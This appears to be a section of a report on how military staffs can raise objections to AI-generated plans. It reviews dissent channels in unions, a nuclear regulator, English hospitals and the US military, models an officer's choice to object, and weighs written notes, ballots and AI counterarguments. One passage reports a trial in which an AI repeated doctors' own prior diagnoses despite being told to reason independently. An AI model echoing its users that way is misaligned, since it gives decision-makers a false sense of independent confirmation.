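The steps below present these findings in the order a commander would need them. None of the evidence comes from a headquarters that plans with AI, and even the best-supported steps come from companies and hospitals.

| When | What the commander does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | Tells the staff about a criticism of the commander's own planning, and does so again regularly | Evidence: a field experiment with effects after a year (Coutifaris and Grant) |
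| Weeks before | Has each officer's immediate boss hold regular one-to-one meetings | Evidence: a large randomized trial with a small effect (Fernández Castro) |
| Before the AI tool runs | Makes a named officer responsible for checking each important figure | Mostly inference, from the finding on accountability |
| When the output appears | Asks junior section heads for problems, by name, before giving any opinion | Surveys support the invitation (Nembhard and Edmondson); the timing is inference |
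| When somebody objects | Asks a question, sends someone to check and sets a time for the answer | Inference, with indirect support from simulations |
| At the decision | Says what became of each objection and that the argument is now over | Inference |
| After the operation or exercise | Reviews who noticed what, and when they said so | Evidence from medical teams, cited by Weiss and colleagues |

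The commander's first reply to an objection probably matters most, because everyone in the room is watching. Dufresne offers indirect support for this from a study of how leaders debriefed anaesthesia teams after a simulated emergency. Teams felt less safe when the leader made negative judgements, and also when the leader mixed opinions with questions in the first ten minutes, even in a balanced way. O’Donovan and McAuliffe take this as a reason for leaders to avoid judging people's performance early. A commander could follow the same advice by starting with questions, although a planning meeting differs from a debriefing.

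In the major's case, the tool ranks the northern bridge first at 14:00. Without commenting on the ranking, the commander asks logistics what would stop the fuel from getting across. The major mentions the engineer report. The commander asks how old it is, sends the engineer to confirm the figure by 14:20 and thanks the major for checking. At 14:20 the engineer reports that sappers strengthened the bridge at noon and it can now carry the tankers. The commander keeps the northern route, explains why to the staff and says the major was right to ask. The next officer who has a doubt will have seen that the major was wrong about the bridge and suffered no harm for raising it.

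Most of the steps supported by evidence take place weeks before planning starts, while those within the planning cycle rest largely on inference. A headquarters could test some of the latter itself. For example, in an exercise with planted errors, an organizer could toss a coin before each briefing to decide whether the commander speaks first or last. After twenty or thirty briefings, the headquarters would have better evidence on when the commander should speak than any yet published about a military staff using AI.

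## Formal dissent channels where people expect reprisal

A commander may need months to change how a staff treats objections. Many organizations have set up formal dissent channels without waiting for people to feel safe objecting, and some have recorded the results. If no dissent procedure works where people expect punishment, few people should have used these channels, or the channels should have done little to help those who did.

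The table describes five procedures from four settings. Nobody designed any of them for objections to an AI tool's plan.

| Channel | Who may use it | Who decides | Protection promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure in unionized US workplaces | Employees covered by the union's contract | Successive levels of management, then an outside arbitrator | Labour law forbids punishing someone for filing |
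| Non-concurrence at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Employees who help write or review a draft document | The managers responsible for the document | Agency policy against reprisal |
| Differing professional opinion at the NRC | Employees and contractors who dispute an established position | A senior manager, advised by a panel | Agency policy against reprisal |
| Freedom to Speak Up guardians in English health care | Anyone working for an organization that has a guardian | The organization's managers | Confidentiality, plus whistleblowing law |
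| Military whistleblower law (10 U.S.C. 1034) | Members of the US armed forces | Inspectors general investigate, and the services decide on discipline | A ban on reprisal and on blocking contact with Congress or an inspector general |

### What happened to people who filed grievances

A grievance is a formal claim that managers have broken the union's contract, for example by disciplining someone unfairly. Unlike the logistics major, the employee has a union to share the risk, and somebody the boss doesn't employ makes the final decision.

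Employees who file grievances seem to have worse careers afterward. Lewin and Peterson (1999), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Grievance Activity*, followed individual employees of four unionized organizations over two three-year periods. After their grievances ended, filers had lower performance ratings and fewer promotions than colleagues who hadn't filed, and more of them left. Olson (1992), in *Voicing discontent*, read earlier studies as suggesting that managers punish people who file.

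The other explanation is that people who file differ from people who don't. Someone already on bad terms with a supervisor is more likely both to file and to miss a promotion. Lewin and Peterson's earlier research makes this less likely, because filers and non-filers had looked much alike before the grievances were filed. But whatever provoked the grievance, such as a new boss or a failed project, could also have lowered the next rating. Lewin and Peterson also found that supervisors whose staff filed grievances did worse afterwards. A commander might expect division headquarters to treat many dissent forms as a sign of bad leadership, and quietly discourage people from filling them in.

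Procedures in workplaces without a union are a closer match for a headquarters than union procedures are. In the past, employees often didn't trust these procedures and stopped using them. Employees use newer ones more, but still much less than union procedures.

In November 2018 the US Postal Service moved discrimination complaints from phone and post to a mainly online system. According to *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination*, complaints that included a sex-based allegation then rose by about 40 per cent, mostly in counties with above-median broadband access. Comparing those counties with others avoids relying on who chooses to complain. If complaining had greatly harmed or helped women's careers, the gaps between men and women in turnover, hiring and promotion should have changed more in the counties with better access, but they stayed the same.

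Broadband access has little to do with how well someone gets on with the boss, so this is better evidence than a comparison of filers with non-filers. But the result is an average over the whole workforce, and few employees complain in any year, so a penalty that fell only on those who complained could easily go unseen. The result is more useful as a warning that an easier form can bring in many more objections without any visible change in how the organization behaves.

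### Engineers who object at a nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Its dissent channels are the closest to those of a planning staff, because they let specialists dispute a technical judgement that their managers want to approve.

The two procedures apply at different times. NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* explains that an employee with a role in a document can use a non-concurrence to object to it while colleagues are still reviewing it. A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already established. In the major's headquarters, a non-concurrence would apply to the crossing plan before the commander signed it. A differing professional opinion would suit a complaint about a standing rule, such as one that treats the tool's bridge data as authoritative.

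In a review of differing professional opinions, the NRC (2014) found that 18 per cent of employees worried about the effect on their careers and 46 per cent were unsure, so at most 36 per cent were confident that using the procedure would do them no harm. In an assessment of non-concurrence, the NRC (2014) reported that most employees knew about the process and would be willing to use it, though some users felt that they had suffered for it or that the final decision had not reflected their views.

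Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) says that 75 per cent of participants in an internal survey reported poor performance reviews after formally objecting. This figure should worry anyone running a similar procedure, but it doesn't measure an objector's chance of getting a poor review. Only people who had objected could report such a review, and those who felt badly treated had more reason to answer. Some of the reviews may also have been poor even without the objection.

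*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC, cites surveys with worse results. Only 15 per cent of the workforce said they would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53 per cent thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The second figure does not necessarily contradict the NRC's claim that most staff would use that process, because people may overestimate their own courage, underestimate their co-workers' courage, or both.

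Employees were also less likely to say that speaking up was safe when the question came closer to describing contradicting a superior. In a 2015 survey quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, 77 per cent of employees said it was safe to speak up at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Only 68 per cent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 64 per cent believed that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. A fifth had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view, though they could all have heard about the same well-known case. The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledges that another of the study's results, from 2016, might come from a single respondent.

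According to Utility Dive, these figures come from Renee Pedersen's internal study of reprisal. Pedersen had managed both programmes. The NRC later revised its directive on non-concurrence, partly in response to the study and to complaints from users. Speed was still a problem in October 2025, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended resolving differing professional opinions faster, offering ways to settle them without escalation, and matching the effort to the safety significance of the issue. A headquarters would need a much faster process, since a panel that reports next month can't help planners decide about a bridge that the tankers will reach tonight.

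Frightened or doubtful NRC staff did use the agency's dissent channels, so its record is poor evidence for the strict claim that procedures fail without psychological safety. The record better fits the graded claim that procedures work less well as psychological safety declines. The surveys cannot measure how many sound objections staff never filed.

### Guardians in English hospitals

A Freedom to Speak Up guardian hears a worker's concern in confidence, takes it to someone who can act, and checks that the worker gets an answer. Guardians cannot order changes.

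Health workers took 7,087 cases to guardians in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), the final report of the body that trained and supported the guardians. Much of the rise may come from workers having a guardian to go to, rather than from a greater willingness to speak. The number of guardians grew from about 200 to more than 1,500, so cases per guardian fell from roughly 35 to 25 a year.

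Guardians recorded 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, almost exactly as many as in the same months of 2024. In 2.6 per cent of them, the worker reported suffering for speaking up. This figure can't be compared with the NRC's 75 per cent. Guardians' records probably miss penalties that come later, such as a poor evaluation the following spring, and they may include workers who went to the guardian because a manager had already punished them.

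Of the 5,304 workers who gave feedback, 74.1 per cent said they would speak up again. Even if each response came from a separate case, the feedback would cover only about 29 per cent of cases, and dissatisfied workers who gave up may not have filled in the form. Most cases also differed from the major's. Inappropriate attitudes and behaviour were involved in 42 per cent of them, and patient safety or quality in only 17 per cent.

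The annual staff survey is a better guide to workplace climate because it also reaches people who never contact a guardian. In 2025 its score for speaking up fell from 6.45 to 6.37 out of 10, the lowest in five years.

| 2025 NHS Staff Survey | Feel safe raising it | Expect the organization to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

For either kind of concern, at least about 15 in every 100 people would feel safe raising it but don't expect anything to happen. The guardians can do little about that, because their managers decide what to change. A confidential listener can reduce the chance of a penalty (q) without raising the chance of changing the decision (p).

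The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026, after a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended handing over its work. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out who does what now. Hospitals must still have guardians and are responsible for training them. NHS England, which oversees the health service, supports the guardians' networks and collects the data. The office's separate reviews of speaking up and its public register of guardians have ended.

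Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the change would have a "chilling effect" on staff. During NHS England's consultation, some people also worried that guardians would hesitate to bring problems to an organization with power over their employers. The 2025 survey took place after Dash's recommendation but before the closure, so the handover itself didn't cause the fall in confidence, though news of it might have contributed. A dissent channel may one day lose its independent backer, so whoever sets one up should write down the protections while that backer still exists.

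### Reprisal cases in the US armed forces

Section 1034 of Title 10 of the US Code forbids anyone to stop a service member from communicating lawfully with a member of Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing within the armed forces. It also forbids reprisal for protected communications. Reprisal includes making threats and withholding a favourable action, such as a promotion.

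An investigator has to determine whether the person made a protected communication, whether the superior knew about it, whether a harmful personnel action followed, and whether the superior would have taken the same action anyway. The last is very hard to determine when the penalty is a slightly worse evaluation. If a major who dissented loses the top rating, the commander can say that the operations officer had a better year, and may sincerely believe it.

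Between April and September 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general closed nine reprisal investigations and upheld the allegation in one, which concerned the contractor Honeywell, according to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The office also closed four investigations into whether superiors had restricted somebody's communications, and upheld the allegation in two.

Nine cases with one success are far too few to estimate how often complaints succeed. If each complaint had the same chance of success, the result would be consistent with a chance anywhere from under 1 per cent to nearly half. The figures also leave out cases that the individual services investigated and complaints that were never investigated.

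Even with a larger sample, the share of complaints upheld would be ambiguous. Suppose investigators uphold ten of 100 reprisal complaints. Perhaps only ten of the complainants had suffered reprisal and the system found every one, or perhaps 50 had and only a fifth of them could prove it. In a report by Federal News Network, an advocate said that a rate of 4 per cent did not indicate a healthy process and cited an estimate that a good rate was 6 to 8 per cent. Setting such a target means assuming that somebody knows how many complaints are sound.

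A more useful check is to have other people reread the files. POGO's *Internal Review Shows Gross Mishandling of Military Whistleblower Reprisal Investigations* (2012) describes an internal team that did this for the Pentagon's military reprisal office. The team assessed 50 decisions not to take a complaint further and disagreed with 34 of them. This means that those 34 complaints deserved more attention, not that 34 people had suffered reprisal. Still, it is good evidence that weak complaints were not the sole reason for the low success rate.

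Service members were still using the system at the time. POGO's *Pentagon Watchdogs Rarely Side with Military Whistleblowers* reports that military reprisal complaints rose from 357 in fiscal year 2006 to 436 in 2011, although the inspector general's office closed around 70 per cent of complaints without an active investigation in 2011. These figures are old, and the office has since changed its methods. In fiscal year 2018 it received more than 12,000 contacts from potential whistleblowers of all kinds, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The GAO also warned that the office needed to restrict access to case files to protect people's confidentiality.

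Even a complaint that is upheld may not lead to discipline. The inspector general upheld a restriction case in the Georgia Army National Guard, but the general responsible for the outcome closed it in 2025 without acting against the person who had broken the rule. A staff officer who hears about that case learns that complaining can be risky and still change nothing.

### Complaint rules since September 2025

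On 30 September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told hundreds of senior officers that the inspector general process had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) reports that his reforms require inspectors to decide within seven days whether a tip has credible evidence, and to track "repeat complainants". Inspectors must dismiss complaints that lack such evidence, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul Sparks Oversight Alarm*. Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reports that Hegseth's order also tells the inspector general to identify complainants instead of letting them stay anonymous.

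A separate order on discrimination and harassment complaints requires the services to act within 30 days and to hold accountable anyone who knowingly files false complaints or repeatedly files frivolous ones, according to Air University's *Hegseth Says Promotions, Retention to Be Based on Meritocracy, Not Quotas*. The orders also suggest that AI could "classify and route complaints" (Task & Purpose, 2025), which might one day include complaints about other software.

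There is a fair case for some of these changes. An unresolved complaint can hold up an innocent officer's career, and a quick investigation also helps a person who has suffered reprisal. But the changes alter the inequality for anyone thinking of complaining. Losing anonymity raises q. A seven-day test lowers p when someone else holds the evidence, as is usually the case in a dispute about an evaluation. Tracking repeat complainants makes a second complaint riskier than the first, even if both are sound.

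It is too early to tell how many people the rules have put off. The same office, under the department's new name, concluded 15 investigations of senior officials, reprisal and restriction between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with 16 in the previous six months (DoW OIG, *Semiannual Report to the Congress*, 2026). Many of those cases must have begun before the new rules, and a count of finished investigations can't include complaints that nobody made. The number of complaints received and the share that inspectors dismiss in the first week would be much more informative.

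### Comparisons a headquarters can trust

Anyone evaluating a dissent procedure will want to know what happened to the people who used it. Comparing all objectors with all other officers would repeat the weakness in the grievance studies. A better method is to find pairs of officers whom the same commander had ranked about equally before one of them objected, and to compare their next evaluations. A brigade might have two or three such pairs a year, so an army would have to pool several years of results from many headquarters.

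Changes imposed from outside, such as the Postal Service's online form, are also useful. If a division randomly picks half its brigades to get a dissent form in spring and gives it to the rest in autumn, the two groups can be compared fairly over the summer. The comparison should use an outcome such as how many planted errors reach the commander in an exercise, rather than the number of forms submitted.

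Another method is to ask the same people two different questions. In the NHS survey, the gap between how many staff feel safe speaking up and how many expect action is informative even if everyone answers a little too favorably, because that bias should affect both answers. An independent officer can also reread a random sample of rejected objections to see whether the commander had good reasons for rejecting them. This takes an afternoon and requires no survey.

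### Whether the law covers an argument about a bridge

Suppose the major tells the commander that the AI tool has the wrong load limit and later gets a poor evaluation. Section 1034 may offer no protection, because a plan can be bad without involving the kinds of wrongdoing or danger the section covers. It protects what service members tell their own chain of command only when they reasonably believe they are reporting one of these, such as a violation of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

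The major could argue that the risk of tanker crews drowning is a specific danger to safety. That might succeed, but nearly every military plan endangers someone, and an investigator may be reluctant to treat every disagreement about risk as whistleblowing. An objection that the tool's plan would break the law of war, or that staff had skipped a review required by regulations, would be more likely to qualify.

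The major has broader legal protection when talking to an inspector general or a member of Congress, because the law protects any lawful communication with them, whatever the subject. Sending a classified plan to somebody not cleared to read it would not be lawful. The major has the weakest protection when talking to the commander, who is the only one of the three able to reroute the tankers in time.

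A headquarters therefore has to provide its own protection for ordinary disagreement. The commander could state in writing that an honest objection will not count against anyone, and ask a senior officer outside the brigade to review the next evaluation of each person who raised one. The reviewer may notice when an officer's ranking drops right after an objection.

The dissent procedure must also comply with the law. The inspector general found that a Navy captain had broken section 1034 with a letter telling a lieutenant commander to "not communicate" with "other entities" on certain matters, because the letter made no exception for Congress or an inspector general. A brigade order that lets staff raise concerns about the AI tool only through the dissent form could break the same law. Adding a sentence that exempts communications with Congress and inspectors general would fix this.

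### Who should receive the objection

Both p and q depend on who receives the objection. In the worked case, telling the commander is worth 6 to the major, against an expected penalty of 8. Suppose division headquarters is a little more likely to change the plan, with p at 0.15, but the commander will probably find out and see the message as disloyal, which raises q to 0.40. Objecting to division is then worth 0.15 × 50 + 1 = 8.5, against an expected penalty of 16, so the major doesn't object there either.

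Now suppose the brigade has an AI officer, somebody responsible for how the staff uses the planning tool. The officer has no authority over the plan, so p is 0.03, but is also no threat, so q is 0.03. Objecting is worth 2.5 against 1.2. The major speaks, and the tankers will very probably still cross the northern bridge. If the rules require the AI officer to bring any suspected data error to the commander within 15 minutes, p and q might both rise to 0.08, as with the chief of staff in the earlier example. The major still speaks, and the commander now hears about the bridge. (All these numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have tested such an officer in a headquarters.)

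| Recipient | Power over today's plan | Main risk to the objector | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Can change it at once | Writes or shapes the objector's evaluation | Errors that affect the decision being made |
| Higher headquarters | Can overrule it, but slowly | The commander may treat it as disloyalty | Problems the commander can't fix or refuses to hear |
| AI officer | Has to persuade the commander | Small, if the officer is independent | Wrong data and faults likely to recur |
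| Inspector general | None in practice | A formal dispute in which the objector may be named | Lawbreaking and reprisal |

Keeping the AI officer independent is the difficult part. If the brigade commander writes that officer's evaluation, the officer faces the same problem as the major and may soften the message. English guardians had similar trouble. In the year to March 2026, the national office took 184 support calls, and 37 per cent were from guardians who wanted help in their role, often because leaders gave them too little support or time. Written rules should give the AI officer a rater outside the brigade and the right to interrupt the commander.

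The officer also needs somebody higher up who can correct the tool, and the Pentagon's arrangements for this are limited. Its office for responsible AI, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department then had 378 recorded uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. The office mostly provides policy and guidance, while the services and agencies carry out the work.

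The council where these organizations were supposed to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarizes the same audit. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that the council could have helped with difficulties they had during that time. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter. The department accepted the GAO's recommendations to define how the council works and address the staffing problem, so the situation may have improved since February.

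Officials told the GAO that part of the responsible-AI division's job was to speed up AI adoption by removing policy barriers and by building trust through testing and monitoring. Promoting adoption can conflict with monitoring when the tool has faults. If a major reports that the tool keeps routing tankers over weak bridges, someone whose success depends on wider use has a reason to blame the users' training. A headquarters can reduce this incentive by judging its AI officer on how many reported faults get an answer rather than on how often staff use the tool.

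It is probably best for staff to send an objection to today's plan to the commander, with a copy to the AI officer. If the objection is that the tool has the wrong load limit for a bridge, the commander can check the bridge while the AI officer has the limit corrected for every later plan. Higher headquarters could read a sample of the objections each month, after the decisions have been made, so that this doesn't look like an appeal over the commander's head. An inspector can test whether the channel works by asking the AI officer for the last five faults that staff reported, then checking the tool to see whether anyone has fixed them.

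## Safeguards that ask less of the individual

Grievances, non-concurrences and whistleblower complaints all start when somebody decides to object. If the operation is tomorrow and the commander is known for punishing objections, the headquarters has no time to change the commander's habits or find outside raters for the staff. But it can still change its planning routine so that the news about the bridge reaches the commander without requiring much courage from the major.

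The table compares four safeguards that require less of the individual officer. An officer objects if pV + S > qL, and these safeguards work mainly by lowering q, the chance of a penalty.

| Safeguard | What a frightened officer must still do | Term it changes | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written judgements before anyone sees the AI output | Write down what the section knows, contradicting nobody | Lowers q | Nobody compares the notes with the plan |
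| A compulsory objection from every section | Choose a serious objection over a harmless one | Lowers q and raises S | Officers write trivia |
| An anonymous ballot | Mark a paper honestly | Lowers q, but can lower p as well | The subject gives away the author |
| Counterarguments from a machine | Nothing, or support a point the machine has made | May lower q for the next speaker | The commander ignores the machine |

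### Writing before the tool answers

Suppose at 13:30, before anyone runs the planning tool or hears what the commander thinks, the chief of staff gives each section ten minutes to write a short note. Each note lists the figures any plan must satisfy, where each figure came from, and which route the section would choose. No section sees another's note until all are in. The staff then run the tool, and someone who didn't write any of the notes compares them with its output.

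The major writes a note saying that, according to the morning's engineer report, the northern bridge can't carry a loaded tanker. There is no plan to contradict yet, so q might be as low as 0.02. The expected penalty is then 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, against an expected gain of 6, so writing the note is worth the risk. (The numbers in this section are invented, like the earlier ones.) At 14:00 a clerk finds that the load limit in the note differs from the one in the plan. The clerk only has to report the difference, and the major never has to tell the commander that the plan is wrong.

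Researchers have mostly studied this order of work for a different reason, to find out whether people answer better if they think before they see AI advice. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people in Britain two well-known puzzles that most people get wrong at first. Those without AI got 33 per cent right, and those who could consult ChatGPT immediately got 49 per cent. A third group, who could answer alone before consulting ChatGPT, got 67 per cent right in the end.

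The third group's unaided answers were only 38 per cent correct. Most of the gain came afterwards, when the group used about twice as many of the prepared ChatGPT prompts as the people who had immediate access. ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were always right, so consulting it more was likely to help. The experiment therefore can't show whether writing first would help the major, whose tool is wrong about the bridge.

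A trial with doctors found no clear advantage in writing their own analysis before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases. They scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82 per cent when they wrote their own first, and 75 per cent without AI. The difference between the first two scores could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher than those who wrote their own first.

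Both experiments measured accuracy. Participants answered for themselves and had no superior who wanted a particular answer, so the experiments did not measure willingness to disagree with a superior. The argument for early notes in a headquarters is that they let the major state a fact before doing so amounts to an objection. That argument seems sound but is untested.

The doctors' trial also showed that an AI can repeat the opinions it is given, even when its designers have told it to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time if it had received them beforehand, and 3 per cent of the time if it hadn't. If staff paste their notes into the planning tool, it may repeat their own opinion, and the commander will think that two independent sources agree. Staff should give the tool the load limit but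 not their preferred route.

Evidence on whether early commitment prevents automation bias is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites work in which withholding AI advice, or making people commit to a judgement first, reduced the bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of forcing people to think failed. People who have already made their own assessment can still move towards the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants' final estimates gave that advice almost as much weight as their own earlier assessment, and the AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure. By 14:05 the major may sincerely have decided that the tool is right. The chief of staff should therefore keep the original notes and not let anyone edit them.

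*First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of consumer reviews swayed opinions more when people read them before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. If planning works similarly, staff should read the engineer report before the tool's output, because this order would reduce the tool's influence without reducing the report's.

A staff that has worked for the same commander for a year can often guess the preferred option before anyone mentions it, so notes may never be fully independent. Somebody may also run the tool privately at 13:25, since it takes only seconds. A report that arrives at 13:45 won't be in anyone's note, so sections need a way to add new figures later.

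### An objection from every section

Once the staff has presented the options, the chief of staff can require every section to write the strongest reason against each option, including those the commander dislikes. The chief of staff then reads the reasons aloud in a fixed order, without comment. Heng argues that questioning assumptions becomes more important as AI plays a larger part in governments' decisions about whether to use military force. Requiring objections from every section is one way to make that questioning routine.

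An older remedy is to appoint one person as devil's advocate. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, cite research showing that the appointed person often doesn't disagree, may become an outcast for challenging powerful members, and can't express doubts that other people are hiding. Asking every section for objections avoids some of these problems, because the logistics officer argues about fuel and the signals officer about radios, so nobody stands out for objecting.

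If objecting is part of everyone's job, the major's q might fall from 0.20 to 0.10. A serious objection about the bridge is then worth 6 and has an expected penalty of 4, so it is 2 better than silence. The major can also comply by writing that fuel paperwork may arrive late, but that objection has no risk or benefit and is only as good as silence, so the major writes about the bridge. If the commander resents serious objections as much as ever and q stays at 0.20, the serious objection is 2 worse than silence, and the major writes about paperwork instead.

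Requiring a signature makes a trivial objection riskier for the person who writes it. If the tankers end up in the river, investigators will find a sheet on which logistics named late paperwork as the worst problem with the plan. If that prospect raises S from 1 to 4, the serious objection is worth 0.10 × 50 + 4 = 9 against 8, and the major writes it even with q at 0.20. This does use one fear to overcome another. To prevent long defensive lists, the form should allow one objection per section for each option and include spaces for a figure, its source and a quick way to check it. This format also makes it hard to enter a trivial objection such as late paperwork.

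Nobody seems to have published a test of requiring every section of a headquarters to raise an objection. It makes sense to require objections only for the choice between the final options, so that they don't become another routine certification of the kind Wong and Gerras described. An exercise with deliberately planted errors would show how many of the objections are real.

### Anonymous ballots in a staff of eight

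People may express views in writing that they won't say aloud. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) put participants on a video call with six actors posing as fellow participants. The group answered moral dilemmas aloud, and the actors all gave the same prearranged answer. Each real participant spoke near the end and then filled in an individual form. In 56 per cent of cases, the spoken answer differed from the written one.

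Other participants heard a robotic voice they believed was an AI. Their spoken and written answers differed only 2.6 per cent of the time when the voice gave reasons, and 0.8 per cent when it didn't. Yet the AI that gave reasons moved people's answers about as far as the human majority did. People probably hid their disagreement from the human group, whereas the AI's reasons changed their minds.

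Everyone on the calls had the same rank and discussed moral dilemmas, which no engineer's report can settle, so the percentages won't carry over to a headquarters. If the pattern does carry over, a secret ballot can recover doubts that officers are hiding from the commander, but not doubts they lost while reading the tool's explanation. Recovering those requires notes the officers wrote before they saw the output.

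Armed forces already use secret ballots among people of different ranks. Under the United States Code, members of a court-martial vote by secret written ballot, and the most junior member counts the votes. Unlike a verdict, however, an objection to a plan is of little use without an explanation, and the explanation can reveal who wrote it. In a staff of eight, the commander could probably tell who wrote "the bridge can't carry a loaded tanker." Lee and colleagues note that anonymous feedback often fails in small groups for this reason, though nobody seems to have measured how often a commander could identify the writer.

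Suppose the chance of a penalty is 0.20 if the commander knows who objected. If the major writes out the reason and the commander has a 90 per cent chance of identifying the writer, q falls only to 0.18. The expected penalty is then 7.2 against a gain of 6, so the major leaves the paper blank. If the ballot asks only whether anyone doubts the plan, the commander has a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly, and the expected penalty falls to 1. But an unspecified doubt won't often change the plan. With p at 0.02, the gain is 2, so the major ticks "yes" and the commander learns only that someone has a doubt.

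A list of assumptions might work better than either version. The chief of staff prints the dozen assumptions that the option depends on, taken from the sections' notes and the tool's output, and every officer marks the two they trust least. A mark beside "the northern bridge can carry loaded tankers" could have come from logistics, engineering, transport or operations. If the commander can only guess among those four, q is 0.05 and the expected penalty is 2. If somebody then checks the assumptions with the most marks, p might be 0.08, which makes the mark worth 5, so the major marks the bridge.

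Marks are also harder to recognize than handwriting or phrasing. Somebody outside the commander's chain of command should collect the ballots, which should be on paper because an electronic form may record who was logged in. Even so, a commander can ruin the method by asking the room who marked the bridge, because officers will then assume that the next ballot isn't secret either.

### Letting a machine object

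A machine has no career to lose, so a headquarters could have it raise the objections. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on groups with a deliberate imbalance of power. They recruited 96 Korean adults, who had on average two and a half years of work experience, and randomly formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could award the junior a bonus, and the juniors knew that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. (Everyone actually received the same amount.)

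Each group held two 20-minute discussions by text chat, one about whom to promote to team leader and the other about which contractor to hire. The instructions pushed the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. Every group held one discussion without AI, as a baseline. In the other, half the groups had an AI that posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the remaining groups, the junior could also write to the AI privately. The AI reworded the junior's dissent and posted it as its own, among its other counterarguments. The seniors did not know about this.

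| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI restates the junior's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for juniors and made them feel less marginalized, but no safer. The hidden channel, which Lee and colleagues had expected to protect juniors best, made them feel less safe than having no AI. Seniors' ratings hardly changed in any condition.

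Juniors with the hidden channel typed about 709 characters each, compared with 578 without AI, but they sent no more messages, and the increase was no longer significant once Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Seniors did not often give way, and across the experiment about 80 per cent of the groups' decisions matched their preferences.

The seniors discounted the restated messages mainly because the chat labelled them as coming from an AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted whenever the group's did, which made it look contrary for the sake of it. The juniors, who knew that some of those messages were theirs, had to watch the group ignore them. They had to wait for the AI's next turn before their argument appeared, and they couldn't easily defend it without revealing where it came from. One junior wondered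 who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

In the inequality, the hidden channel lowers q, but it also lowers p. If the commander takes the major's objection as one more remark from a machine, p might be 0.02 and q 0.01, making the two sides 2 and 0.4. The major would use the channel, but the tankers would almost certainly still cross the northern bridge. The rewording also hides that the objection comes from a logistics officer who has read this morning's engineer report, which is what makes it worth hearing. If the commander later found out that staff were speaking through the tool, every objection it raised would give the commander a reason to look for the author.

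The experiment is a limited guide to a real headquarters. Only 12 juniors used the hidden channel. The seniors were chosen at random and held the role for an hour. They could withhold a small bonus but couldn't write an evaluation that a promotion board would read, so real subordinates may be much more frightened. The juniors were told what opinions to hold, and neither task had a right answer. Seniors might have yielded more often to someone with a fact they could check. The AI ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer one might argue more consistently, but that wouldn't help with people who ignore it because it is an AI.

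Lee and colleagues consider open counterarguments the better of the two and suggest making groups respond to each one before closing the discussion. In a headquarters, the tool might generate a question about what happens to the fuel if the northern bridge is unusable. The commander would then have to name somebody to answer, and the major could mention the load limit in reply instead of raising it unprompted. But a tool with the wrong load limit is not especially likely to generate a question about the bridge. A second AI with direct access to the engineer reports would be more likely to do so. Without that access, the AI will mostly produce general concerns about weather, timing and the enemy.

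### Summaries without names

AI can also collect concerns from many people and pass on the substance without the names. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) suggests that speaking up normally gives the organization information and gives the speaker the experience of being heard. An AI that gathers and sorts concerns might improve the flow of information while weakening that experience. The paper proposes to test this on about 2,000 consultants at a large firm, comparing an AI agent that talks to staff every week with a human coach who uses surveys, and with no organized channel. Tamme and Levin have not published results yet.

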